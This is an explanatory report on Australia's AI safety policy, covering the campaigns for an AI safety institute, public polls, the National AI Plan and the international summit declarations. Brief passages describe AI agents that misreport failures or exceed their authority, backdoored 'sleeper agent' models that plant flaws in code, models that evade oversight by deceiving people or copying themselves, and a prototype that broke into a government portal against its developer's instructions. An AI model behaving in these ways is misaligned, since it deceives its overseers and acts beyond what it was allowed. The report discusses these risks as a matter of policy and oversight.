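To show that existing measures were inadequate, the charity surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law about five threats.

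| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least "moderate" harm likely within five years | "Significant" or worse harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that fail at the task and hide or misreport it | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Agents that exceed their authority | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
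| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The experts rated loss of control as the least likely of the five to cause harm soon, but 54% of them expected more than 1,000 deaths or at least A$20 billion in damage if it happened. The likelihood figures sound more alarming than they are, because a loss of A$20 million with no injuries counts as "moderate" harm, and one bad cyber attack on a large company could cost that much. The experts may also be unrepresentative, since people who agree to answer a safety charity's questions may be more worried than their colleagues.

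The rest of the submission dealt with preparation inside Australia. Good Ancestors wanted a separate government crisis plan for AI incidents, with procedures for containing models and shutting down agents. It wanted critical infrastructure law to cover all data centres that train or run AI models. It also asked agencies to be more careful when buying AI. It warned, for example, about "sleeper agents", models that behave well in tests but do something harmful when they meet a hidden trigger, such as a date or keyword. A supplier could in theory sell the government a programming assistant that passes every test and then plants flaws in official software.

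In its Senate submission, the charity Good Ancestors proposed using the import conditions set under Australia's biosecurity rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a person who wanted to build a dangerous virus might do the same after getting help from a chatbot. The screening requirement would not depend on regulating AI models, and it would work whichever model the person had used, or if they had used none.

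Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* (2025) contains the charity's most ambitious proposals. It recommends an institute and an Act for 2025, along with recruiting Australian AI experts from overseas, strengthening the voluntary safety standard, bidding to host an international AI summit, and investing in computing infrastructure. For later years, it proposes a global treaty that would cap the capability of AI systems, share the benefits, and stop AI companies from becoming more powerful than countries. Australia could promote such a treaty but could do little to enforce it, whereas one minister could set up an institute within a year.

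### What Australians told the pollsters

The campaign often cites the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), which the University of Queensland ran online with the research group Ready Research between 18 January and 5 February 2024. The researchers recruited 1,141 adults from a commercial panel, with quotas for age, gender and state, and used census data to adjust the results to the national population.

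Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, reported that 86% of respondents wanted a new government body to regulate AI and about two-thirds would support a six-month pause in development. The 80% in the title agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The survey statement referred to "the risk of extinction" and was worded similarly to a public statement that AI researchers and executives had signed in 2023.

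Few people would deny that preventing human extinction is important, whatever the cause, so agreeing with such a statement does not show how likely people think extinction is or what they would give up to prevent it. Better evidence comes from another question, which asked people to choose their top three priorities for government action on AI. They chose "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" most often, even though other options included company liability and reducing job losses. But the term "dangerous" is broad, and some respondents may have been thinking of scams or faulty cars.

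The researchers repeated the survey in 2025 with 933 people and included more questions that asked them to choose between options. The technical report is dated 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) reports that 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 74% worried more about too little regulation than too much. About 80% would accept a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

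These results are more informative than simple agreement. But the question about delay stated that waiting would reduce the risk tenfold. In practice, nobody knows how much a delay would reduce it, so someone who supported the delay in the question might still oppose a real one.

The figure of 4,000 in Noetel's title should be read with more caution. In the survey, 94% of people expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel says kills about 150 people a year. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or roughly five full Dreamliners crashing every day, the image he opens with. That toll is an annual average derived from forecasts of a possible catastrophe by 2100, not the rate at which AI is killing people now. The forecasts he cites range from 2% to 25%.

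Other polls also find a worried public, though they measure different things:

- The share of Australians who say that AI's risks to society outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). The question does not separate catastrophic risks from job losses or deepfakes.
- In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan found that one in four Australians thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within two decades. In SARA the year before, about one in three thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. The time limits and wording differ too much to show a trend.
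- People ranked the use of AI in attacks above a severe economic crisis as an emerging threat, in two Australian National University surveys with more than 12,000 responses, reported in Canberra Daily's *ANU*.
- A survey of 2,010 adults in January 2026, described by Calabrese (2026), in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, found that 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones when they could not choose a balanced option. Their main concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. Only 9% had heard of the Institute or the National AI Plan, according to Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), an account of the same survey.

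Together, the polls are good evidence that most Australians want more AI regulation. They are weaker evidence that frontier risks are the main reason, and most respondents have probably never had to choose between a safety institute and an AI Act.

### Objections from researchers and business

Many Australian researchers and digital rights groups thought the campaign had its priorities wrong. When AI executives and academics signed the 2023 statement on extinction, digital ethicists and other researchers called it hype that distracted from the technology's real dangers, Information Age reported in *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war?*. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission* (2024) to the Senate inquiry similarly argued that there was no need for "far-future hypothetical scenarios" when more than a decade of case studies already showed how AI harms people. The group added that hype about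 AI, whether hopeful or fearful, often serves the companies that make it.

This objection has some force. Ministers and officials have limited time, and a company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Some of Good Ancestors' evidence came from companies, including warnings by OpenAI and Google that their models were approaching or crossing thresholds for helping with weapons. The SARA results don't settle the matter. Respondents were least concerned about surveillance and biased decisions, but those harms fall mainly on minorities, and a national average can hide their concerns.

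The campaign replied that the government should deal with both. In its 2023 letter, it asked for catastrophic risks to be considered alongside known ones, and Good Ancestors' submission that year covered misinformation and algorithmic bias. Independent evaluation would also help with hype, since outside testers could check a company's claims. The two sides have since moved closer. In July 2026 ADM+S, a university research centre on automated decision-making, listed nudify apps, scams and chatbots that isolate teenagers as harms that were "already here", but also warned about AI agents that do not yet have adequate controls.

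Business groups worried more about duplicated rules and compliance costs, which the technology industry body AIIA had also raised in the guardrails consultation. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort", because poorly designed rules could slow innovation and existing privacy, consumer and discrimination law could address many of the risks.

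Good Ancestors' proposal to adopt international standards partly addresses the concern about duplication, since a developer that already follows a standard abroad would have little extra to do. In response to the Commission, Noetel argued that consumer law does not cover the distinctive risks of autonomous systems, and that distrust is holding back adoption more than regulation would. Only 23% of people in his survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. He asked for mandatory testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Nine in ten respondents said such safeguards would increase their trust.

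The argument about trust is the weakest part of the campaign's case. Its white paper claims a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust", based on Tech Council of Australia research. That research compared fast with slow adoption of AI and found 61% less economic value in the slow case, but it does not show that an AI Act would move Australia from slow to fast adoption. In Noetel's own survey, privacy was the most common reason for not using AI, at 57%, against 32% for distrust of the companies. Privacy reform might therefore do more for adoption than rules about dangerous capabilities. Safety is the better argument for those rules, because existing law gives nobody a clear duty to test a frontier model for such capabilities before it can do damage.

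### Requests and outcomes by December 2026

Some of the campaign's requests have since become policy, though not necessarily because of the campaign. The institute had other supporters, including Microsoft, and the government announced its frontier duties only after the Medicare portal incident. One submitter who had asked for an institute welcomed it in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* but objected that the government's April 2026 reply to the Senate committee ignored the misuse of highly capable models.

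| Request | Who asked, and when | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise catastrophic risk from AI | Open letter, 2023 | Adopted | The interim response of January 2024 named "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" |
| Work with other countries on AI governance | Open letter, 2023 | Adopted | Australia signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations |
| Support AI safety research, including in universities | Open letter, 2023 | Adopted in part | The Institute studies emerging risks, but it is a government body |
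| Create an AI safety institute | Joint submission, 2024; open letter, 2025 | Adopted | Ministers announced it in November 2025, inside the industry department |
| Pass an AI Act with guardrails for high-risk uses | Open letter, 2025 | Not taken up | The government dropped the ten mandatory guardrails |
| Place binding safety duties on frontier developers | Good Ancestors, 2024 and 2025 | Promised | Albanese announced six duties in November 2026, subject to legislation |
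| Set up a dedicated AI regulator | Noetel and colleagues, 2024 | Promised for frontier AI | Albanese announced a regulator to enforce the six duties |
| Apply safety requirements during development | Good Ancestors, 2025 | Promised | The proposed standards include security controls at all stages of development |
| Require companies to report AI incidents | Good Ancestors, 2025; Noetel, 2026 | Promised only for consideration | The government accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting |
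| Negotiate a treaty that caps AI capability | Good Ancestors, 2025 | Not taken up | The declarations that Australia signed at Bletchley and Seoul set no cap |

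## The National AI Plan and reliance on existing law

In November 2024, a Senate committee urged the Australian government to pass an AI Act and to treat general-purpose models as high-risk under it. A year later, the government released the National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws and regulators instead. The plan dropped the ten proposed mandatory guardrails, including the duty on frontier developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

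### What the Senate committee recommended

The first three of the committee's 13 recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) propose a dedicated Act for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The Act would define high risk by general principles and a list of examples that explicitly includes general-purpose models, such as large language models.

The committee rejected fitting the guardrails into existing laws. It feared that this would leave gaps in protection, and that Parliament would have to keep updating many laws as the technology changed. It accepted that a new Act might duplicate some existing rules.

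Senators had heard about catastrophic risk. The Parliament of Australia described frontier models as systems that could severely threaten public safety, for example by designing chemical weapons or evading human control. But the committee listed general-purpose models as high-risk mostly for other reasons, including the developers' market power, their secrecy about training data, their use of copyrighted and personal material, and the evasive answers it had received from Amazon, Google and Meta. Only its point about the breadth and scale of the models' possible uses relates closely to catastrophic harm. The committee wanted stricter testing but did not say what developers should test for.

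Coalition senators James McGrath and Linda Reynolds disagreed with the majority more about regulation than about the danger. In their *Dissenting report*, they called AI an unprecedented threat to cyber security and privacy, but wanted a policy that would not hinder jobs and productivity. Senator David Pocock wanted the government to "go further, faster", AAP reported in *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright pirates*.

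### How the government dropped the guardrails

Ed Husic, who had led the work on the guardrails, lost the industry portfolio to Tim Ayres in May 2025. By August, Labor's caucus was split between Ayres' "lighter touch" and Husic's call for a comprehensive framework, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). That month, the Productivity Commission recommended that ministers pause the guardrails. The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December.

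Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision a "major reversal". Fraser (2026) complained in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that the government had abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice. The government also scrapped an AI expert body in February 2026, after spending 15 months and A$200,000 setting it up.

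Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, also pointed out that the government never acknowledged the contradiction with its earlier position. In January 2024, it had found that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms, particularly for frontier models. The plan's safety chapter neither explains the change nor mentions the guardrails. Ministers may have had good reasons for changing course, but they left the Productivity Commission to make most of the public case for it.

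### The Productivity Commission's argument

The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), delivered eight days after the plan, estimates that AI could add about A$116 billion to Australia's GDP over a decade. The Commission worried that poorly designed rules would forfeit some of that gain. It recommended AI-specific regulation only where the government cannot adapt existing law and technology-neutral rules (rules that apply whatever tool someone uses) would not work. Its premises hold up better for ordinary uses of AI than for risks that no existing regulator is responsible for.

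The Commission argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new, so regulators should concentrate on the extra harm AI adds. This argument holds for deepfakes and largely for misuse, since hacking a hospital and releasing a virus were already crimes before AI. It holds much less well for loss of control, because it is hard to name an older product that could pursue a goal against its maker's instructions and resist attempts to stop it. The Commission listed this risk, citing the International AI Safety Report, but did not discuss it further.

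The Commission's main practical proposal was "gap analyses", in which each agency checks whether its own laws can deal with AI. It based the idea on a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The TGA found its law largely suitable but thought that terms such as "manufacturer" might need amendment. This approach works well when an agency already has a law to review. No agency administers a law on what general-purpose models can do, so a frontier risk could go unexamined even if every agency did its job.

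Good Ancestors presented its survey of 64 experts as an answer to the call for a gap analysis. Greg Sadler, the survey's lead author, accepted that the TGA should handle medical devices and the aviation regulator should handle aircraft, but said that nobody was responsible for the broader risks of general-purpose models. The survey collects opinions, and a legal review would have been stronger evidence. However, the Commission did not name a regulator responsible for those broader risks.

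The order of the gap analysis and the guardrails also matters. The Human Technology Institute, a university research group, proposed doing a quick analysis alongside the guardrails. The Commission replied that nobody could show how guardrails designed without the analysis would fit with other rules. The concern is reasonable for banks and medical device makers, which already have detailed rules to follow, but a duty to test whether frontier models could help with weapons would have overlapped with few existing rules.

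The Commission preferred technology-neutral law because it lasts longer and leaves fewer loopholes. A ban on discrimination in hiring, for example, should apply whether or not the employer used software. But the Commission conceded that this approach sometimes fails, and gave cars as an example. Australia requires each vehicle model to meet design rules before anyone can import it, because general law would not adequately protect people from design defects.

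Like a car manufacturer, the developer of a frontier model knows most about its product's faults and can do most to fix them, while an Australian business that buys access can do little. Sadler similarly said that it made no sense to tell drivers to install their own airbags. The analogy is imperfect, since customs officers can hold a car at a port but not a model that Australians use over the internet. The comparison also weakens the Commission's objection that the guardrails might capture common tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Cars are regulated even though they are common, and these chatbots run on some of the most capable models in the world.

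Another objection was that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and record keeping, and did not directly prevent harm. Rules about outcomes are often better, because a company can find the cheapest way to comply and a court can penalise it if it fails. But such rules are poorly suited to catastrophes. A penalty after an engineered pandemic would not undo the deaths, and the damage might far exceed what the developer could pay. Before such an event, a regulator can assess only the developer's processes and test results.

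The Commission's evidence on costs came mainly from the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It cited studies in which technology venture investment fell by 24% relative to the United States and the number of new apps entering the market halved, but acknowledged that most of this evidence was short-term. The comparison is loose, because the privacy law covers almost every business that handles personal data, whereas frontier rules would bind a few large developers. Most of Australia's economic gains from AI will come from using models rather than training them, as the Commission said, so the main danger would be that a developer withheld its products.

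Having no rules can also create uncertainty. MYOB, an accounting software company, told the Commission it wanted to know who in the supply chain would be legally responsible. A law that made developers responsible for dangerous capabilities would have answered part of that question.

The Commission found no international consensus that Australia could follow. Jurisdictions with broad AI laws accounted for about 35% of OECD GDP, and those without any AI law for 49%. These figures cover all AI regulation, so they do not show how much of the OECD regulates frontier models. The Commission classed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as narrow, but it applies to frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state. The European Union also had rules for the most capable models. Australia could have copied either set of rules and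 still been the "regulation taker" the Commission wanted.

The Commission allowed AI-specific law as a last resort, and a duty to test frontier models might well have qualified. But it applied that criterion only to "use cases", which a dangerous model still in a developer's laboratory does not have.

### What the plan's safety chapter contains

The safety chapter of the National AI Plan is mostly about harms that regulators already handle. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists crime and abuse that AI makes easier, harm to First Nations people and their cultural property, algorithmic bias, sexual deepfakes, fraud, privacy breaches, disinformation and cyber threats. The actions address these harms and include changes to consumer law, restrictions on "nudify" apps, privacy reform and reviews of AI in health care.

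The passages about national security are more general. The department expects AI to worsen existing risks and create "new and unknown threats". It says the Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, but it does not explain that AI might help someone make a pathogen. The chapter never mentions loss of control.

The department mentions advanced models in a few places in the plan. It promises research on their capabilities and risks, and "decisive action" where necessary as frontier systems emerge. In the part on international work, it says security agencies cooperate with partners on emerging threats, and its example is the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Yet the plan has no rules for companies that are trying to build AGI. The department also does not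 define the term or say what would happen in Australia if a company succeeded.

The chapter's most useful idea for frontier policy is a distinction between "upstream" risks and "downstream" harms. Upstream risks come from a model's capabilities and the way its developer built and trained it. Downstream harms are what people experience when someone uses the system. The Australian AI Safety Institute is supposed to work on both, but its position differs between them:

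| | Upstream risks | Downstream harms |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A model can explain how to make a virus more infectious | A lender's software rejects applicants unfairly |
| What the Institute does | Studies the capability, shares findings, advises and publishes research | Monitors the harm and advises the responsible regulator |
| Who can compel the company to act | The plan names nobody | The existing regulator, under its own law |

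The Institute therefore provides information, whereas the guardrails would have created duties. This could work reasonably well for downstream harms, because a regulator with legal powers can use the Institute's advice. If the Institute found a serious upstream risk, it could warn ministers, who would have to persuade the developer to act or ask Parliament for a new law.

The plan also asks existing regulators to report gaps in the law to the Institute. A regulator is most likely to notice gaps in the laws it enforces, so this arrangement has the same weakness as the Commission's gap analyses.

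For emergencies, the department relies on the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, the general policy for handling national crises, and promises to consider how AI incidents fit into it. The department says the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if "bad actors or broader harms" require more regulation. It does not specify what would trigger intervention, such as a level of capability or a type of incident.

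### An example: a dangerous model before its release

Suppose a company in the United States finishes training a model in January 2026 and plans to release it in April. In its own tests, the model guides people with no laboratory experience through most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. The company tells nobody outside. The following Australian laws come closest to applying:

| Law | Whom it binds | When it could apply | What it could do here |
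|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic goods law | Makers and suppliers of medical products | Before sale | Nothing, unless the company offers the model for a medical purpose |
| Privacy law | Organisations that handle personal information | Before and after release | Protect personal data, but not limit what the model knows about viruses |
| Consumer law | Businesses that supply consumers in Australia | Mostly after release | Ban an unsafe product or help victims claim compensation |
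| Online safety law | Online services that Australians use | After release | Restrict illegal content, which probably excludes most scientific advice |
| Criminal law | Anyone who prepares or carries out an attack | Once someone starts preparing | Punish the attacker, and the company only if it knowingly helped |

Between January and April, none of these laws requires the company to test the model for such abilities, report what it found or delay the release. Australia does check some products before sale through the TGA, but the TGA's powers depend on a product's intended purpose. They do not cover a general-purpose chatbot, which has no intended medical purpose, even if it can answer virology questions better than many doctors.

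Consumer law comes closest to giving ministers a preventive power, because it lets them ban consumer goods that may injure people. A minister might try to use this power against the chatbot in April. The company could reply that an online model is a service rather than a good, and a ban in Australia would not stop someone overseas from using the model to start a pandemic. The minister would also need to know about the danger, and no law requires the company to disclose it. The Institute could discover the danger by testing the model, but only if the company agreed.

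If someone did release a virus, victims could argue that the model had a safety defect. A court would then have to decide whether a model that correctly answers a dangerous question is defective, and whether the attacker's crime relieves the company of responsibility. The Productivity Commission noted that AI can make responsibility and causation harder to establish. The charity Good Ancestors argued in its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* that the gap between what AI can do and how safe it is creates fundamental problems for the concepts behind consumer law.

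The law is even less suited to loss of control. Hacking offences generally depend on a person's intention, and it is unclear whose intention would count if the same unreleased model broke into an Australian computer against its developer's instructions, much as OpenAI's prototype did in June 2026. The industry department observed in 2024 that many laws presume that humans take the actions and make the decisions.

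In the example, police could still use existing law to arrest someone preparing an attack. But they could use it only against the attacker, and almost always after the model was available. Changing what the company does before April would require a new law or the company's cooperation.

### The April 2026 response and Hunter Jay's letter

The government responded to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the final report. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say which ones the government accepted. It addressed the proposed AI Act and the status of general-purpose models together with recommendations on workplace safety and automated decisions. The government implied that it had rejected the Act by stating that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The government did not say whether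 it considered general-purpose models high-risk.

The response said that the Institute would test frontier models but "will not be a regulator". The government said it was considering where it might need to do more as new frontier capabilities emerged, and gave a dozen examples of its work. Most were on topics such as copyright, stalking apps and AI in schools. Only the examples on national security and crisis management had much bearing on catastrophic risk.

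Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, replied in a letter titled *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*. He argued that the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk: misuse of highly capable models, particularly for cyber attacks and engineered pathogens, and loss of control. He thought the danger from pathogens might become serious within months, and he expected loss of control to become a risk in two to five years.

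Jay objected that Australians were depending on the voluntary caution of private companies. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was meeting the government in Canberra on the day of the response and saying, "The cyber risks are serious. The bio risks are serious." Jay wrote that a government reply to a report on adopting nuclear energy would discuss physical safety. He wanted the Institute to do technical safety research as well as evaluations.

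Jay was right about loss of control, which the response does not mention, but he overstated his case on misuse. The response refers to the group on synthetic biology and AI, and reports Home Affairs' view that AI will "almost certainly amplify and reshape" national security risks. But it does not describe what the group has done or what the government expects of developers. The Senate committee's report had named both chemical weapons and the evasion of human control, which would weaken any government argument that the inquiry was about adopting AI rather than frontier safety.

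### The government's case for flexibility

Ayres presented the decision not to have a stand-alone AI Act as pragmatic realism, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks*. His department argued that existing laws are flexible and let regulators use expertise they already have. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported that Ayres promised to keep refining the plan as the technology changed. The Business Council of Australia welcomed the plan as a step towards a "once-in-a-generation economic opportunity", according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

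There is a good argument for waiting, because a law passed in early 2025 might have quickly become outdated. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* cites a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described almost 50 years ago: nobody can foresee the need to change regulation while changing it is easy, and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

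Waiting to change the law is least risky when harms start small. If shops begin to use AI to charge some customers more, the government can respond to complaints by amending consumer law. But the first clear case of harm from an engineered pathogen could be a catastrophe.

Many of the plan's critics were concerned about everyday harms. Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails* reported that Greens senator David Shoebridge dismissed "glib assurances" about existing laws. The Lowy Institute's critic called reliance on old legislation a "structural gamble", but he was more concerned about privacy, employment and competition than about what he called the "abstract" debate over frontier AI. The criticism that applies best to frontier models came from the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, whose *EFA condemns government's opportunity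 first AI plan* described the existing rules as a patchwork of laws that mostly operate after the fact.

An Act like the one Good Ancestors proposed in August 2025, with standards that a minister or regulator could update, would have given the government more flexibility. Without one, a government that later decided it wanted binding rules would have to start by drafting an Act. In July 2026, Albanese announced a return to binding rules, and his government does not expect to legislate until early 2027.

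## What Australia promised at the international AI summits

While the government was deciding what to do about the guardrails at home, it also endorsed declarations at four international AI summits. The Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations describe misuse and loss of control more plainly than the government's later National AI Plan does. None of the declarations is a treaty, and no court or regulator enforces them. Most of their sentences express concern without committing governments to action, but a few contain undertakings specific enough to check. Australia has largely met the undertakings on cooperation and research, some of them late, but has not yet met those on rules for frontier models.

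### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Australia, the United States and China among the 28 countries represented, alongside the European Union. Husic confirmed in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* that Australia had signed.

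The signatories saw particular safety risks in highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They said these risks could come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about risks in cyber security and biotechnology. They accepted that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The commitments were much vaguer. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop "risk-based policies" in their own countries. Those policies would include more transparency from developers, tools for safety testing, and "relevant public sector capability". Each country could take its own approach, and there was no deadline. The signatories only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities.

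Public sector capability is probably the easiest of these to check, because a government either employs people who can test a frontier model or it doesn't. Risk-based policies are harder to check, because a government could describe almost any AI guidance as one, even though the agenda was specifically about frontier risk.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three documents, and Australia agreed to all of them. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a short declaration and an annex on safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer statement the next day. All three are in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

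The ministers' statement covers frontier risk in more detail than the other summit texts. On misuse, ministers recognised that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. On loss of control, they recognised that a model might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. They acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models.

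Australian officials therefore had an agreed description of the danger, but they made little use of it in the guardrails paper four months later or in the National AI Plan.

Ministers also recognised their role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries. This applies to Australia even though it imports its models. A second passage, on promoting outside evaluations, covers only models developed in the signatories' own countries, so it required little of Australia. The passage on frameworks is limited to available models, so it would not have covered the OpenAI prototype that entered the Medicare portal. Ministers did recognise a "pressing need" to consider safety throughout a model's life, but they did not commit to any action on it.

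Ministers came closest to setting a deadline when they discussed risk thresholds. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

The leaders' annex, which was about science, listed steps that governments "may" take, including sharing information on models' capabilities and monitoring safety incidents. Because these steps were optional, nobody had to warn Australia about a dangerous model or an incident.

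### The companies' separate commitments

Sixteen AI companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe made their own promises at Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government said the companies would take input from governments and AI safety institutes when setting thresholds beyond which they would consider risks unmanageable.

National leaders only "note" these commitments in their declaration. Australia was not a party to them and gained no right to inspect companies' work or penalise a company that broke its commitments. The companies' promises matter more than the governments' in one respect, because a developer can stop a training run and Australia usually can't. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) summarises the International AI Safety Report's findings. It counts 12 companies that published frontier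 safety frameworks in 2025, but describes the frameworks' implementation as mixed and difficult to verify from outside.

### Whether Australia promised to found an institute

At the Seoul summit, leaders wrote that they "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, "research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". Campaigners for an AI safety institute treated this as a promise to create one, but a government with a suitable research programme at its national science agency could have argued that it already complied.

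The government's account of its summit commitment changed over time. After the summit, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced that Australia would join an international network of institutes and that the department would coordinate Australia's part. The announcement did not mention founding an institute. A ministerial briefing in the department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), cleared by an official on 24 November 2025, described the commitment as one to "collaborate with international partners on AI safety".

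The next day, ministers went further. Ayres (2025), in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, called the Institute a commitment that Australia had signed up to in Seoul. His assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said at the same press conference that in Seoul the government had "committed to establish" an institute. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) welcomed the announcement but described the 2024 commitment more narrowly, as one to join the network.

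The narrower reading fits the text better. But ministers chose the broader one, so it is reasonable to judge the government's timing by it.

Critics had been doing so for months. In April 2025, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) called Australia the only signatory that had not met its Seoul commitments. This claim presumably counts the European Union's AI office as meeting the commitment for Germany and Italy, which also signed the leaders' declaration but have no seats of their own in the network.

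### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) confirms that Australia agreed to the closing text, which the French presidency (the Élysée) published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* reports that 61 countries were among the signatories, but the United Kingdom and the United States were not.

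Participants called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", but their priorities were the public interest and narrowing digital divides. The statement does not describe the weapons or loss-of-control risks that ministers had recognised nine months earlier. It also sets no thresholds for severe risk, although ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by then.

Australian officials did more in Paris than the statement suggests. They sat on the steering committee and worked on the "Trust in AI" track, which covered the network of institutes, the scientific report and the commitments companies made in Seoul. They also co-chaired side events with Malaysia on safe AI in the region. This diplomatic work was useful but created no new duty for Australia on frontier risk.

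The New Delhi summit followed in February 2026. Charlton wrote in *20 years of partnership* that he was leading the Australian delegation. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists Australia as an endorser, along with the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the agreement as non-binding and reports that the week produced few binding commitments.

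The New Delhi text has a section on secure and trusted AI, which recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. Its main product is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. It does not mention misuse or loss of control, and contains no commitment on either that Australia could be held to.

The summits attracted more signatories as their texts on frontier risk became weaker. The hosts' priorities probably explain the weaker texts better than the need for broad agreement does, since China and the United States had both accepted Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm. Britain called its meeting an AI Safety Summit, whereas India organised its declaration around subjects such as access to AI, skills and economic growth.

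### The international network of AI safety institutes

The leaders at Seoul wanted a network to connect government bodies working on AI safety. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. A fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

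Australia joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes a year before it announced its own institute. It could do so because the network also admitted "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety and evaluation, according to the mission statement in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Australia's industry department represented the country and relied on outside expertise.

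Australia's contributions before the Institute existed were modest but real:

- Research money: CSIRO, the national science agency, was investing A$2.2 million a year in research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake images and impersonation.
- A research agenda: Australia and Canada led the network's publication on managing the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025).
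- Tests across languages: Australian specialists helped to check whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales' AI Institute.
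- Tests of agents: all of those groups except Harmony Intelligence contributed to an exercise on AI agents that the network reported in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cyber security.

Of these, the tests of agents' cyber abilities bear most directly on catastrophic risk. Synthetic content is a serious problem, but far from a catastrophic one. The network's early exercises were also largely about method. In its pilot, testers used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, and examined general knowledge, made-up answers and performance across languages. They learned that small differences in procedure can change the results. Governments need to know this before they compare their findings, but they cannot use it to identify dangerous models.

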